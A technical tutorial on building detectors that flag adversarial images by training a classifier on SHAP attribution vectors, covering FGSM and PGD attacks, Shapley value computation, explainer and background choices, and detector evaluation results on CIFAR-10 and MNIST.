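# Using SHAP attribution vectors to detect adversarial inputs to a neural network

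## Adversarial inputs, Shapley values and what a detector measures

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed, within a small bound, so that a neural network classifies it wrongly. The change is usually too small for a person to notice, so a photograph of a car still looks like a car even though the network labels it a cat. One kind of defence leaves the network unchanged and adds a second model, a detector, to flag such inputs. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, proposed a detector that uses SHAP values, which divide a network's output among its input features or internal neurons. The protected classifier is the network whose inputs the detector checks, and a clean input is one that nobody has perturbed to mislead that network.

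### How attackers make adversarial inputs

Let f be the protected classifier, x an input and c its correct class. An input x′ = x + δ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ c and the size of the perturbation δ is below a small limit ε. Attackers measure that size in one of three ways. The L0 distance is the number of input values that changed, the L2 distance is the Euclidean length of δ, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets every colour value in the image change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, while an L0 limit of 5 lets only five values change, but by any amount. Fidel and colleagues describe each distance as an approximation to the difference that a person would perceive.

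The attack at the centre of this literature is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. θ is the classifier's weights, and y is the true label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss would change as each input value rose. FGSM keeps only the signs of these rates and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the attacker also has to clip the result to legal values (0 to 255 for an 8-bit image).

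A linear score shows why such small changes add up. Take s = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the input values. To raise s as far as the L∞ limit allows, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. Each input then contributes ε times its absolute weight, and the score rises by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where n is the number of inputs and m the mean absolute weight. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 the score shifts by about 0.96, although the average input contributes only 0.0003 of that. Applied downwards, the same shift takes a log-odds score from 0.48 to −0.48, and so a probability from 62% to 38%. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because the pushes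 cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each input moves up or down by ε at random, the expected shift is zero and its standard deviation is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the attack's effect.

For logistic regression this arithmetic is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They proposed that FGSM also works on deep networks because those networks are too nearly linear, but this explanation is disputed. A network built from piecewise-linear units computes a different linear function on each of many regions of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the FGSM direction tends to cross more of these regions than a random direction does, which is hard to reconcile with a network that behaves linearly around the input.

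A single step has its limits. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, FGSM produced error rates of only 63–69% on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, as ε went from 2 to 32. A sixteenfold larger step bought very little, presumably because the gradient at x is a poor guide to the loss far from x. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

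x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection back into the allowed set. Under an L∞ limit, if a value differs from the original by more than ε, Π resets it to the nearest end of its permitted range. Fidel and colleagues treat PGD as a variation of BIM, and the two procedures are nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack restricted to gradient information would do much better, which is one reason PGD became the usual benchmark.

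Tests of detectors often include two other attacks. *DeepFool* (2015) describes one that approximates the nearby decision boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest, and repeats until the label changes. The resulting perturbations are very small, but not guaranteed to be the smallest possible. The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the search for an adversarial input as an optimisation problem, with a loss function tailored to the chosen distance measure.

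### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. A game is a function v that assigns a payoff v(S) to every group S of players, with nothing for the empty group. When player i joins a group S, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value of i is the average of that contribution over all orders in which the n players can join:

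φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when all the players are placed in a random order.

To explain a model, the features become the players and the model's output becomes the payoff. Suppose that a score is f = 2x₁x₂ + x₁x₃, that the input is (1, 1, 1), and that an absent feature takes the value 0. Features 1 and 2 together earn 2, features 1 and 3 together earn 1, all three earn 3, and every other group earns nothing. There are six orders of joining:

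| Order of joining | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The formula gives the same answer. For feature 1, the groups are the empty group, {2}, {3} and {2, 3}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so φ₁ = 0 + 2/6 + 1/6 + 3/3 = 1.5. Feature 1 has the largest Shapley value because the other features contribute nothing without it.

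Every row of the table adds up to 3, so the means do too. This is the additivity property, by which the values sum to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, the reference input that supplies the values of absent features. The term is used inconsistently. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this property efficiency, completeness or local accuracy, and keeps "additivity" for a different axiom, under which the Shapley values of two games added together are the sums of their separate values. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives additivity as the game-theoretic name for local accuracy. In work on SHAP detectors, additivity normally means that the values sum to the difference from the baseline.

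Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to model outputs under the name SHAP, with the model's expected output as the baseline. An exact calculation needs the payoff of all 2ⁿ groups of features, which is infeasible for an image, so SHAP methods for networks approximate it. The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the approximation. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), the two features get ½ each, but against (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, since only the second differs from the baseline. Both attributions are correct for their baselines. A detector therefore has to use the same baseline for every input, or the attribution vector (the list of SHAP values for one input) will vary for reasons unrelated to an attack.

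### Why contributions might betray an attack

Because SHAP values are additive, an attack that changes the classifier's "cat" score for a photograph of a car must also change the sum of the SHAP values for "cat" by the same amount, provided the baseline is fixed. That change isn't enough for a detector, because a clean photograph of a cat also has a high "cat" score. The detector can work only if the contributions that produce the perturbed car's score are distributed differently from those for real cats.

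In the simplest case, a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), its weight times its deviation from its average. An FGSM step that raises the score changes xⱼ by ε · sign(wⱼ), so the SHAP value rises by ε|wⱼ|. In the CIFAR-10 example, all 3,072 SHAP values (except any with zero weight) rise slightly, for a total of 0.96. A clean input with the same score would probably have a less uniform pattern, with large positive contributions partly offset by large negative ones. However, the change to each SHAP value can be much smaller than the value itself. A pixel value 0.25 above its average, with a weight of 0.01, has a SHAP value of 0.0025, about eight times the change the attack makes to it. A detector therefore can't rely on any single SHAP value and has to find a pattern across many. In a deep network the effective weights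 also change from input to input, so the linear case is only a guide.

Fidel and colleagues looked for such a pattern in a deep network. They computed a SHAP value for each neuron of the penultimate layer (the last layer of units before the class scores) with respect to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and drew the result as a grid with one row per neuron. The grid for a clean picture of a car had five distinctive rows. After a targeted PGD attack changed the picture's label to "cat", only two of the five remained, and part of a cluster typical of clean cats had appeared. They also used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data, to project the grids of many inputs into two dimensions. The plot showed ten clusters of clean inputs, one for each class, and a separate cluster of adversarial ones. It is better evidence than the single car, which they picked as an illustration, but it covers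 only attacks they generated themselves.

A second piece of evidence comes from outside image classification. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) ranked the features of a network-traffic classifier by SHAP value before and after attacks. A feature based on acknowledgement flags fell from 2nd place on clean traffic to 11th under FGSM and 6th under PGD, while the top feature stayed first throughout. The values reported for FGSM and DeepFool match to the last printed digit in many rows, which is unlikely for two such different attacks, so it is safer to count them as one result. The ranking also describes a whole set of inputs, so it can shift a good deal even if no single attacked input stands out from the clean ones.

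### Robust and non-robust features

Why should an attack produce an odd mix rather than a faithful imitation of the new class? Fidel and colleagues take their answer from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. There a feature is any function g that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance, and the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

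E[ y · g(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · g(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because it selects features only by their correlation with the label. For cars, the presence of wheels would be a robust feature, while a non-robust one might be a faint texture that happens to occur with cars in the data and that an attacker can reverse without visibly changing the picture.

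In the main experiment supporting this view, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A network trained on it nevertheless classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, against 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. When they instead chose the new class by a fixed rule, so that any remaining robust features were associated with the wrong class, accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

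On this account, an adversarial image of a car has robust features that point to "car" and non-robust features that point to "cat". Clean inputs should seldom show this conflict. Ilyas and colleagues identify the features a deep network uses with the activations of its penultimate layer, so the conflict should be visible there. Fidel and colleagues speculate that the two surviving rows in their example are robust features of the car and the three lost rows are non-robust ones. They also expect adversarial inputs to rely more heavily on non-robust features. That would be a weaker sign of an attack than the conflict, because a standard classifier also relies on non-robust features for clean inputs.

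This theory has not been established as the cause of adversarial inputs. Ilyas and colleagues allow that there can be other sources, and cite perturbations constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that do not exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for such inputs, which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) re-examines robust and non-robust features across different ways of training a model and rejects the slogan that adversarial examples are features. The theory gives a detector's builder a reason to try attribution vectors, but it makes no prediction about adversarial bugs. A detector can work even if the theory is false, but it needs the attribution vectors of clean and adversarial inputs to differ, including for attacks its builder has not seen.

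### Measuring a detector

A detector usually gives each input a score, and its operator flags every input that scores above some threshold. The true positive rate is the fraction of adversarial inputs that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the fraction of clean inputs that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both, so either rate means little without the other. In their survey of earlier detectors, Fidel and colleagues include one that compares the classifier's outputs before and after smoothing the image and reducing its colour depth. They list its true positive rate on CIFAR-10 as 0.845 at a false positive rate of 0.05.

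Whether a false positive rate of 0.05 is tolerable depends on how common attacks are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are adversarial, that detector would catch about 8 of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2 in 100 flags would be correct. Published tests seldom include such a low share of attacks. Accuracy depends directly on that share, so it can be very high even when the detector is useless in practice.

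AUC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate as the detection threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at low false positive rates. If a detector ranks 3% of clean inputs above every adversarial input and everything else correctly, its AUC is 0.97, about the figure Fidel and colleagues report for theirs, but it catches no attacks at any threshold with a false positive rate below 3%. A detector that instead ranks 3% of adversarial inputs below every clean input, and everything else correctly, also has an AUC of 0.97, but it can catch 97% of attacks with no false alarms. An operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms should therefore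 ask for the true positive rate at a stated low false positive rate.

A detector's measured performance also depends on which inputs the test includes. A perturbed input that the classifier still gets right is not adversarial by the definition above, and a clean input that it gets wrong may have an unusual attribution vector. In the same survey, a detector based on clusters of internal activations has an AUC of 0.92 on CIFAR-10, which rises to 0.95 when the test includes only correctly classified inputs.

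### Detection and robustness

A detector does not make the protected classifier any better. The classifier still calls the perturbed car a cat, and the detector at best raises an alarm, after which somebody has to reject the input or find its true label another way. Making the classifier itself robust is a different aim, which Mądry and colleagues state as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

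The inner maximum represents the attacker's best perturbation of each input, and the outer minimum represents training the network against it. In practice they trained on PGD inputs, and their best networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. If a classifier's loss were low for every allowed perturbation, that would guarantee that no attack within the bound could do much harm.

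Detection is attractive because it needs no retraining of the classifier and, apart from false alarms, does not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. If an attack fools the classifier on 95 inputs in 100 and the detector has a true positive rate of 0.9, fewer than 10 wrong labels get through. This figure can't be fairly compared with the robust CIFAR-10 network's 54 errors in 100, because those errors come from attacks aimed at the whole defence, whereas the 0.9 in this example is measured on inputs made to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector would search within the same bound for a perturbation that produces both a wrong label and a low detector score. A true positive rate measured on ordinary FGSM or PGD inputs puts no limit on how often that search succeeds.

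## Computing the SHAP attribution vector

Four choices determine the attribution vector for an input: the explainer (the algorithm that approximates the SHAP values), the background set (the reference inputs that supply values for absent features), the classifier output to explain, and the order of the SHAP values in the vector. All four have to be the same when the detector is trained and when it is used.

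### The explainer

Fidel and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both used DeepExplainer, the routine for neural networks in the SHAP software library. It builds on an earlier method called DeepLIFT. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed DeepLIFT to explain the difference between a network's output for an input and its output for a reference input. DeepLIFT runs the network on both and records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. It then works backwards from the output, giving each step a multiplier, which is a contribution divided by the change that produced it. In a linear layer the multiplier is the weight. At an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, it is

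m = Δy / Δx

where Δx is the change in the function's input and Δy the change in its output. This is the Rescale rule. If a ReLU receives −1 for the reference and 3 for the input, then Δx = 4, Δy = 3 and m = 0.75. The ordinary gradient at 3 is 1, which would overstate the change by a third. Where Δx is close to zero, the gradient replaces the ratio, because dividing by a tiny number is unstable.

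DeepLIFT takes the product of the multipliers along each path from an input feature to the output and sums these products over all paths, as backpropagation does with gradients. The feature's contribution is this sum times the change in the feature, and the contributions of all features add up to the change in the output. One backward pass computes the contributions of all features to one output.

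The Rescale rule only approximates the Shapley value, because it treats each nonlinearity separately from the sum that feeds it. For example, a small network can compute the smaller of two inputs as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With input (3, 1) and reference (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output both change by 2, so its multiplier is 1. Rescale therefore gives feature 1 a contribution of 3 − 3 = 0 and feature 2 a contribution of 0 − (−1) = 1. The Shapley values are ½ each, because neither feature alone raises the minimum. Shrikumar and colleagues' other rule, RevealCancel, handles the positive and negative parts of a change separately. It gets ½ each here but takes more computation. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) compared such rules on a sum of four inputs passed through one ReLU. Its refined version of RevealCancel came much closer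 to the exact values than Rescale did. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes DeepLIFT and its SHAP extension as biased estimators. It reports a lower bias for DASP, a method that propagates probability distributions through the network and needs many more evaluations.

Integrated gradients replaces the ratio with an average of gradients along the straight line from a baseline b to the input x. Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, built a detector on this variant and applied it to the pixels of images classified by Inception-V3, an ImageNet network. With m steps, the value for feature i is

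φᵢ = [ (xᵢ − bᵢ) / m ] · Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at b + (h/m)(x − b), for h = 1, …, m

For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), each partial derivative at step h of m is h/m. Averaging over the steps gives each feature an attribution of (m + 1)/(2m), while the exact value is ½. With 10 steps, each feature gets 0.55 and the total is 1.1 instead of 1. With 100 steps, the total is 1.01.

As the number of steps grows, however, integrated gradients approaches the Aumann-Shapley value, an extension of the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, rather than the Shapley value itself. In the network that computes a minimum, feature 2 is the smaller one all along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, as the Rescale rule does. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that Rescale amounts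 to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) warns that different ways of applying the Shapley value to a model give very different attributions, so readers cannot reproduce a paper's vectors if it reports only "SHAP values".

The gradient routine in the SHAP library, GradientExplainer, uses many references instead of one. Its method is expected gradients, for which innsight's *Expected Gradients*, a manual page for an R package, gives the formula

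φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) ]

The average runs over references x′ from the background set and over positions α between 0 and 1. Software estimates this average from random draws of x′ and α, so two runs on the same input can give different vectors.

KernelSHAP needs no gradients. It picks groups of features, fills in the absent features from the background, runs the classifier on each composite input and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the presence or absence of each feature. Lundberg and Lee prove that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values if every group of s features out of M has the weight

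π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of groups of that size. The empty group and the full group get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the baseline output and the actual output exactly. For the three-feature score f = 2x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ used earlier, the other six groups all have weight 1/3, and the fit returns 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the same values as the table of joining orders.

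That fit uses all 2ᴹ groups, so for larger M, KernelSHAP samples them. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a single MNIST digit. TrustyAI, an open-source explanation library, samples 2,048 + 2M groups by default, which is 8,192 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. With this default, the three explainers need roughly the following computation to explain one such image for all ten classes.

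| Explainer | Settings | Network passes for one image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepExplainer | 100 references | 1,000 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 1 baseline, 50 steps | 500 backward |
| KernelSHAP | 8,192 groups, 100 references | 819,200 forward |

Even counting the forward pass that each backward pass needs, KernelSHAP takes a few hundred times as much computation as DeepExplainer. It is also noisy, because a different sample of feature groups gives a different vector, whereas DeepExplainer with a fixed background always returns the same vector for the same input. For a detector, this noise is probably worse than DeepExplainer's bias. A biased value can differ between clean and adversarial inputs as reliably as an exact one, but random error makes the two kinds of input harder to tell apart. KernelSHAP makes sense mainly when the builder can query the classifier but has no access to its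 gradients.

### The background set

Lundberg and Lee originally defined the method behind DeepExplainer with the average input as its only reference, which gives wrong values for a nonlinear network. Suppose the model is a single ReLU and the background set contains the inputs −2 and 2. Their average is 0, so an input of 3 gets a SHAP value of 3. The correct value is 2, because the output for the input is 3 and the average output over the background is 1. Using −2 and 2 as separate references gives values of 3 and 1, and their mean is 2. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging over references in this way gives the SHAP values for the background distribution, and DeepExplainer now does this. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that KernelSHAP's solution for several baselines is also the mean of the single-baseline solutions, and that one regression on the averaged outputs finds it.

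A black reference image seems neutral, but it can understate the importance of dark regions in a photograph. Chen and colleagues found that a zero baseline gave low attributions to the dark parts of pictures on a CIFAR-10 network, while using 1,000 random references also gave credit to dark regions that plausibly mattered.

The documentation of the SHAP library recommends 100 to 1,000 random samples. Cost grows in proportion to the number of samples N, while the error of the estimated averages shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a tenfold increase in cost cuts the error to about a third. (The documentation attaches the 1/√N to the variance, but the variance of an average falls as 1/N.)

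Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured how much SHAP values vary with the choice of background sample. They trained a small network to predict deaths in intensive care, drew 100 different backgrounds at each of several sizes and ran DeepExplainer with each one. For the patient's age, the variance of the absolute SHAP value, summed over patients, was 153.31 with 100 background samples, 22.16 with 500 and 11.21 with 1,000. If the sum covers all 13,476 patients in their explanation set, the typical spread for one patient was about 0.11 with 100 samples and 0.03 with 1,000, which is large for a value that explains a probability. The study covers one dataset and one small network, so its figures don't transfer to an image classifier, but the variance should still fall as the background size grows.

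A detector's builder can avoid most of this variation by drawing the background once and reusing it for every vector, so that every vector has the same error in its reference averages. If the builder computes the clean vectors with one background and the adversarial vectors with another, the detector could score well merely by telling the two backgrounds apart.

The composition of the background matters as well as its size. Chen and colleagues explained the predicted mortality of a 67-year-old man. Compared with the general population, his age and sex accounted for much of his high risk, but compared with other men over 60, they no longer mattered. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) argues for backgrounds with equal numbers from each class. A random draw of 100 CIFAR-10 images could easily contain 7 or 13 cars rather than 10, but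 it is easy to take exactly 10 images from each class instead. Sharma and colleagues drew their background from the classifier's clean training data, which keeps test inputs out of it.

### A closed form for the penultimate layer

Fidel and colleagues explain the penultimate layer, and if the explained outputs are logits (the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities), no explainer is necessary. Let h be the vector of penultimate activations. The logit for class k is

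z_k = b_k + Σⱼ W_jk hⱼ

where W_jk is the weight from neuron j to class k and b_k is a constant. Take one background input with activations h′. When neuron j joins a group, its activation changes from h′ⱼ to hⱼ, and the logit changes by W_jk(hⱼ − h′ⱼ). The other members of the group make no difference, so this is neuron j's marginal contribution in every order of joining, and therefore its Shapley value. Averaging over the background set replaces h′ⱼ with its mean μⱼ:

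φ_jk = W_jk (hⱼ − μⱼ)

This is Lundberg and Lee's linear-model formula again. For the baseline and the SHAP values to sum to the logit, the baseline has to be the mean logit over the background, b_k + Σⱼ W_jk μⱼ. Lundberg and Lee give it as the constant b alone, which is correct only if the weighted background means sum to zero.

Suppose the penultimate layer has two neurons with background means μ = (1, 2), and there are two classes, A with weights (2, −1) and B with weights (−1, 1). Both bias terms are zero, so the baseline logits are 2·1 − 1·2 = 0 for A and −1·1 + 1·2 = 1 for B. A clean input has activations (3, 1), and an attack changes them to (1.5, 3).

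| Input | Class | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Logit minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, h = (3, 1) | A | 2·(3 − 1) = 4 | −1·(1 − 2) = 1 | 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Clean, h = (3, 1) | B | −1·(3 − 1) = −2 | 1·(1 − 2) = −1 | −3 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Perturbed, h = (1.5, 3) | A | 2·(1.5 − 1) = 1 | −1·(3 − 2) = −1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Perturbed, h = (1.5, 3) | B | −1·(1.5 − 1) = −0.5 | 1·(3 − 2) = 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |

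The logits for A and B are 5 and −2 for the clean input and 0 and 1.5 for the perturbed one, so the label flips from A to B. The values add up in all four rows. Both neurons support A in the clean input, but in the perturbed one neuron 1 still supports A while neuron 2 opposes it.

For the CIFAR-10 network of Fidel and colleagues, which has 64 penultimate neurons and ten classes, computing the whole vector takes one forward pass and 640 multiplications. DeepExplainer gives the same values because its rule for linear layers is exact. Integrated gradients also gives them if its baseline has activations μ, and it needs only one step because the gradient is constant. The choice of explainer therefore makes no difference here, and the choice of background makes very little. If the mean of neuron 1 were 1.2 instead of 1, its value for class A would fall by 0.4 for every input, clean or adversarial.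 A detector trained on the shifted vectors would lose no accuracy, but one trained with the old mean and run with the new one would receive a shifted vector for every input.

### Logits or probabilities, and for which classes

If the explained output is a softmax probability, the closed form no longer holds, because each neuron's contribution depends on the other neurons. In the two-neuron example, with μ as the only reference, the probability of A is 0.27 for the reference, 0.999 for the clean input and 0.18 for the perturbed one. The exact Shapley values for that probability are (0.50, 0.23) for the clean input and (0.24, −0.33) for the perturbed one. They still sum to the change in probability from the reference, which is 0.73 for the clean input and −0.09 for the perturbed one. With several references, the Shapley values are averages over the references and generally differ from the values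 for μ.

The SHAP attributions also depend only on h, the weights of the last layer and the activations of the background inputs, so for a fixed background, two inputs with the same h always get the same vector. At this layer, neither kind of output gives a detector information that the activations lack, which affects how many numbers to keep.

Another drawback of probabilities is that they saturate. Suppose another input lies twice as far from the reference as the clean one, with h = (5, 0). Its logit values for A are (8, 2), double the clean input's (4, 1). Its probability values are (0.39, 0.34), compared with (0.50, 0.23) for the clean input, so the value for neuron 1 falls even though its contribution to the logit has doubled. The probability was already near 1 and could barely rise, so the two values still sum to about 0.73. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit for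 this reason.

Attacks often produce saturated outputs. In an example from Saito and Wang, the classifier labels a clean picture "African elephant" with 99.00% confidence and its perturbed copy "ping-pong ball" with 99.21%. The SHAP values for these two probabilities must have nearly the same total, apart from the difference in baselines, while those for the logits could differ in size as well as in pattern. If a classifier returns only probabilities, the builder can convert them to log-odds first, and TrustyAI has a setting that rescales its explanations this way.

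Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so part of each logit contribution may have no effect on the classification. Shrikumar and colleagues remove that part by subtracting each unit's mean contribution over all classes. In the example, the clean values become (3, 1) for A and (−3, −1) for B, and the perturbed values become (0.75, −1) and (−0.75, 1). It isn't clear that a detector should remove this part, because an attack can change it even though it has no influence on the label. In the example, it changes from (1, 0) for the clean input to (0.25, 0) for the perturbed one.

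Fidel and colleagues don't report which background set they used or whether they explained logits or probabilities. Their notation treats the softmax as the network's last layer, which suggests they explained probabilities, but anyone repeating their work would have to try both logits and probabilities.

The builder must also decide which classes to explain. Explaining only the predicted class, rather than all ten in CIFAR-10, makes the vector a tenth as long and, with DeepExplainer, takes a tenth of the backward passes. The true class can't be used because nobody knows the true label when the detector is running. In the example, the clean input would have the vector (4, 1), which explains A, and the perturbed input would have (−0.5, 1), which explains B. These vectors are hard to compare unless the detector also receives the predicted class, because the first number involves a weight of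 2 for A and −1 for B. Fidel and colleagues avoid this problem by including every class in a fixed order. DeepExplainer's ranked_outputs option explains only the highest-scoring classes and orders them by score. The same position can therefore refer to different classes for different inputs, so the builder has to store the class indices returned with the values.

### Storing the vectors

In PyTorch, DeepExplainer can take a network and one of its layers. According to the SHAP documentation, it then returns SHAP values for that layer's input. Explaining the penultimate activations therefore requires passing the final linear layer. Passing the penultimate layer gives values for the activations one layer earlier.

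The format of the result depends on the library version. For a network with one input and several outputs, versions since 0.45.0 return a single array indexed by sample, then feature, then class. Earlier versions returned a list with one array per class. Flattening the new array for the clean input in the example gives (4, −2, 1, −1), while joining the old arrays end to end gives (4, 1, −2, −1). Both have the same length, so a detector trained on one order will accept the other without an error and score it wrongly. It is safest to store the vectors with the library version, the background inputs, the classifier's weights and the type of output explained.

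Sharma and colleagues computed their vectors once and stored them for training and testing, which avoids repeating the step that takes the most computation. Storage space is seldom a problem for penultimate-layer vectors. Fidel and colleagues used 46,931 vectors of 640 numbers in their CIFAR-10 experiment, which take up about 120 megabytes at four bytes per number. Vectors covering all 3,072 input values for each of the ten classes would take up nearly 6 gigabytes.

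### Checking the values

DeepExplainer checks additivity by default, using the mean output over the background as the baseline. A failure can mean that the network contains an operation the explainer doesn't handle, or that the network is still in training mode, where dropout disables units at random and the output varies between runs. Turning off the check suppresses the error but leaves the incorrect values in the detector's training data.

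Attributions can pass the additivity check and still be wrong. In the network that computes a minimum, the Rescale rule's (0, 1) has the same sum as the correct (½, ½). KernelSHAP enforces additivity when it fits its values, so they pass no matter how few groups it samples. For integrated gradients, the gap between the sum and the required total is informative because it shrinks as the number of steps grows.

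For logits at the penultimate layer, the builder can compare the explainer's output with W_jk(hⱼ − μⱼ). The two should agree to within rounding error, and this test also catches a wrong layer, a scrambled class order or an output that is a probability instead of a logit. For other layers or outputs, there is no exact answer to compare with, but the builder can compute the vectors for a few dozen clean inputs and their perturbed copies using several different backgrounds. If changing the background changes a vector about as much as the attack does, the detector will depend heavily on that particular background, and a larger one is worth the extra computation.

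## Training a detector on labelled clean and adversarial inputs

Once every input has an attribution vector, detecting attacks is an ordinary supervised learning problem. The builder labels vectors from clean inputs 0 and those from adversarial inputs 1, then trains a binary classifier to predict the label. Fidel and colleagues described this procedure for images in a 2020 IJCNN paper, and other researchers later adapted it to text.

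### Collecting the examples

The builder needs the protected classifier, a supply of clean inputs and software that implements the attacks. Fidel and colleagues used two open-source attack libraries, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and repeated these steps:

1. Draw a clean input at random from the classifier's training data.
2. Draw an attack method, a distance measure and settings such as the perturbation limit and the number of steps.
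3. Draw a target class other than the true one.
4. Run the attack, and keep the result only if the classifier assigns it to the target class.

They varied the settings because different settings produce different perturbations, which they expected to help the detector recognise attacks that were not in its training data. Drawing the target class at random also keeps the detector from relying on the classifier's predicted label. If most adversarial examples were classified as "cat", the detector could score well by flagging every input classified as "cat".

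The filter in step 4 skews the training set towards attacks that often succeed, because the procedure runs a fixed number of attempts whether or not they succeed. If PGD reached its target in 95 attempts out of 100 and FGSM in 19, the training set would contain five PGD inputs for every FGSM input. FGSM is probably the most underrepresented, because a single step seldom moves an image into one particular class. A builder who mainly expects FGSM can instead run each attack until it has produced a set number of successes. The filter also discards inputs that end up in a class other than the original or the target, although they are adversarial by the usual definition.

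### Training the detector

For each input they kept, Fidel and colleagues computed the penultimate-layer attribution vector for all ten classes. They ran the whole procedure on two protected classifiers, with these results:

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Protected classifier | ResNet-56 | small convolutional network |
| Classifier's test accuracy | 93.39% | 99.25% |
| Penultimate neurons | 64 | 128 |
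| Numbers in each vector | 640 | 1,280 |
| Training vectors, clean / adversarial | 19,463 / 10,134 | 27,239 / 26,500 |
| Test vectors, clean / adversarial | 9,339 / 7,995 | 9,910 / 9,679 |
| AUC, attacks seen in training | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| AUC, attacks omitted from training | 0.965 | 0.973 |

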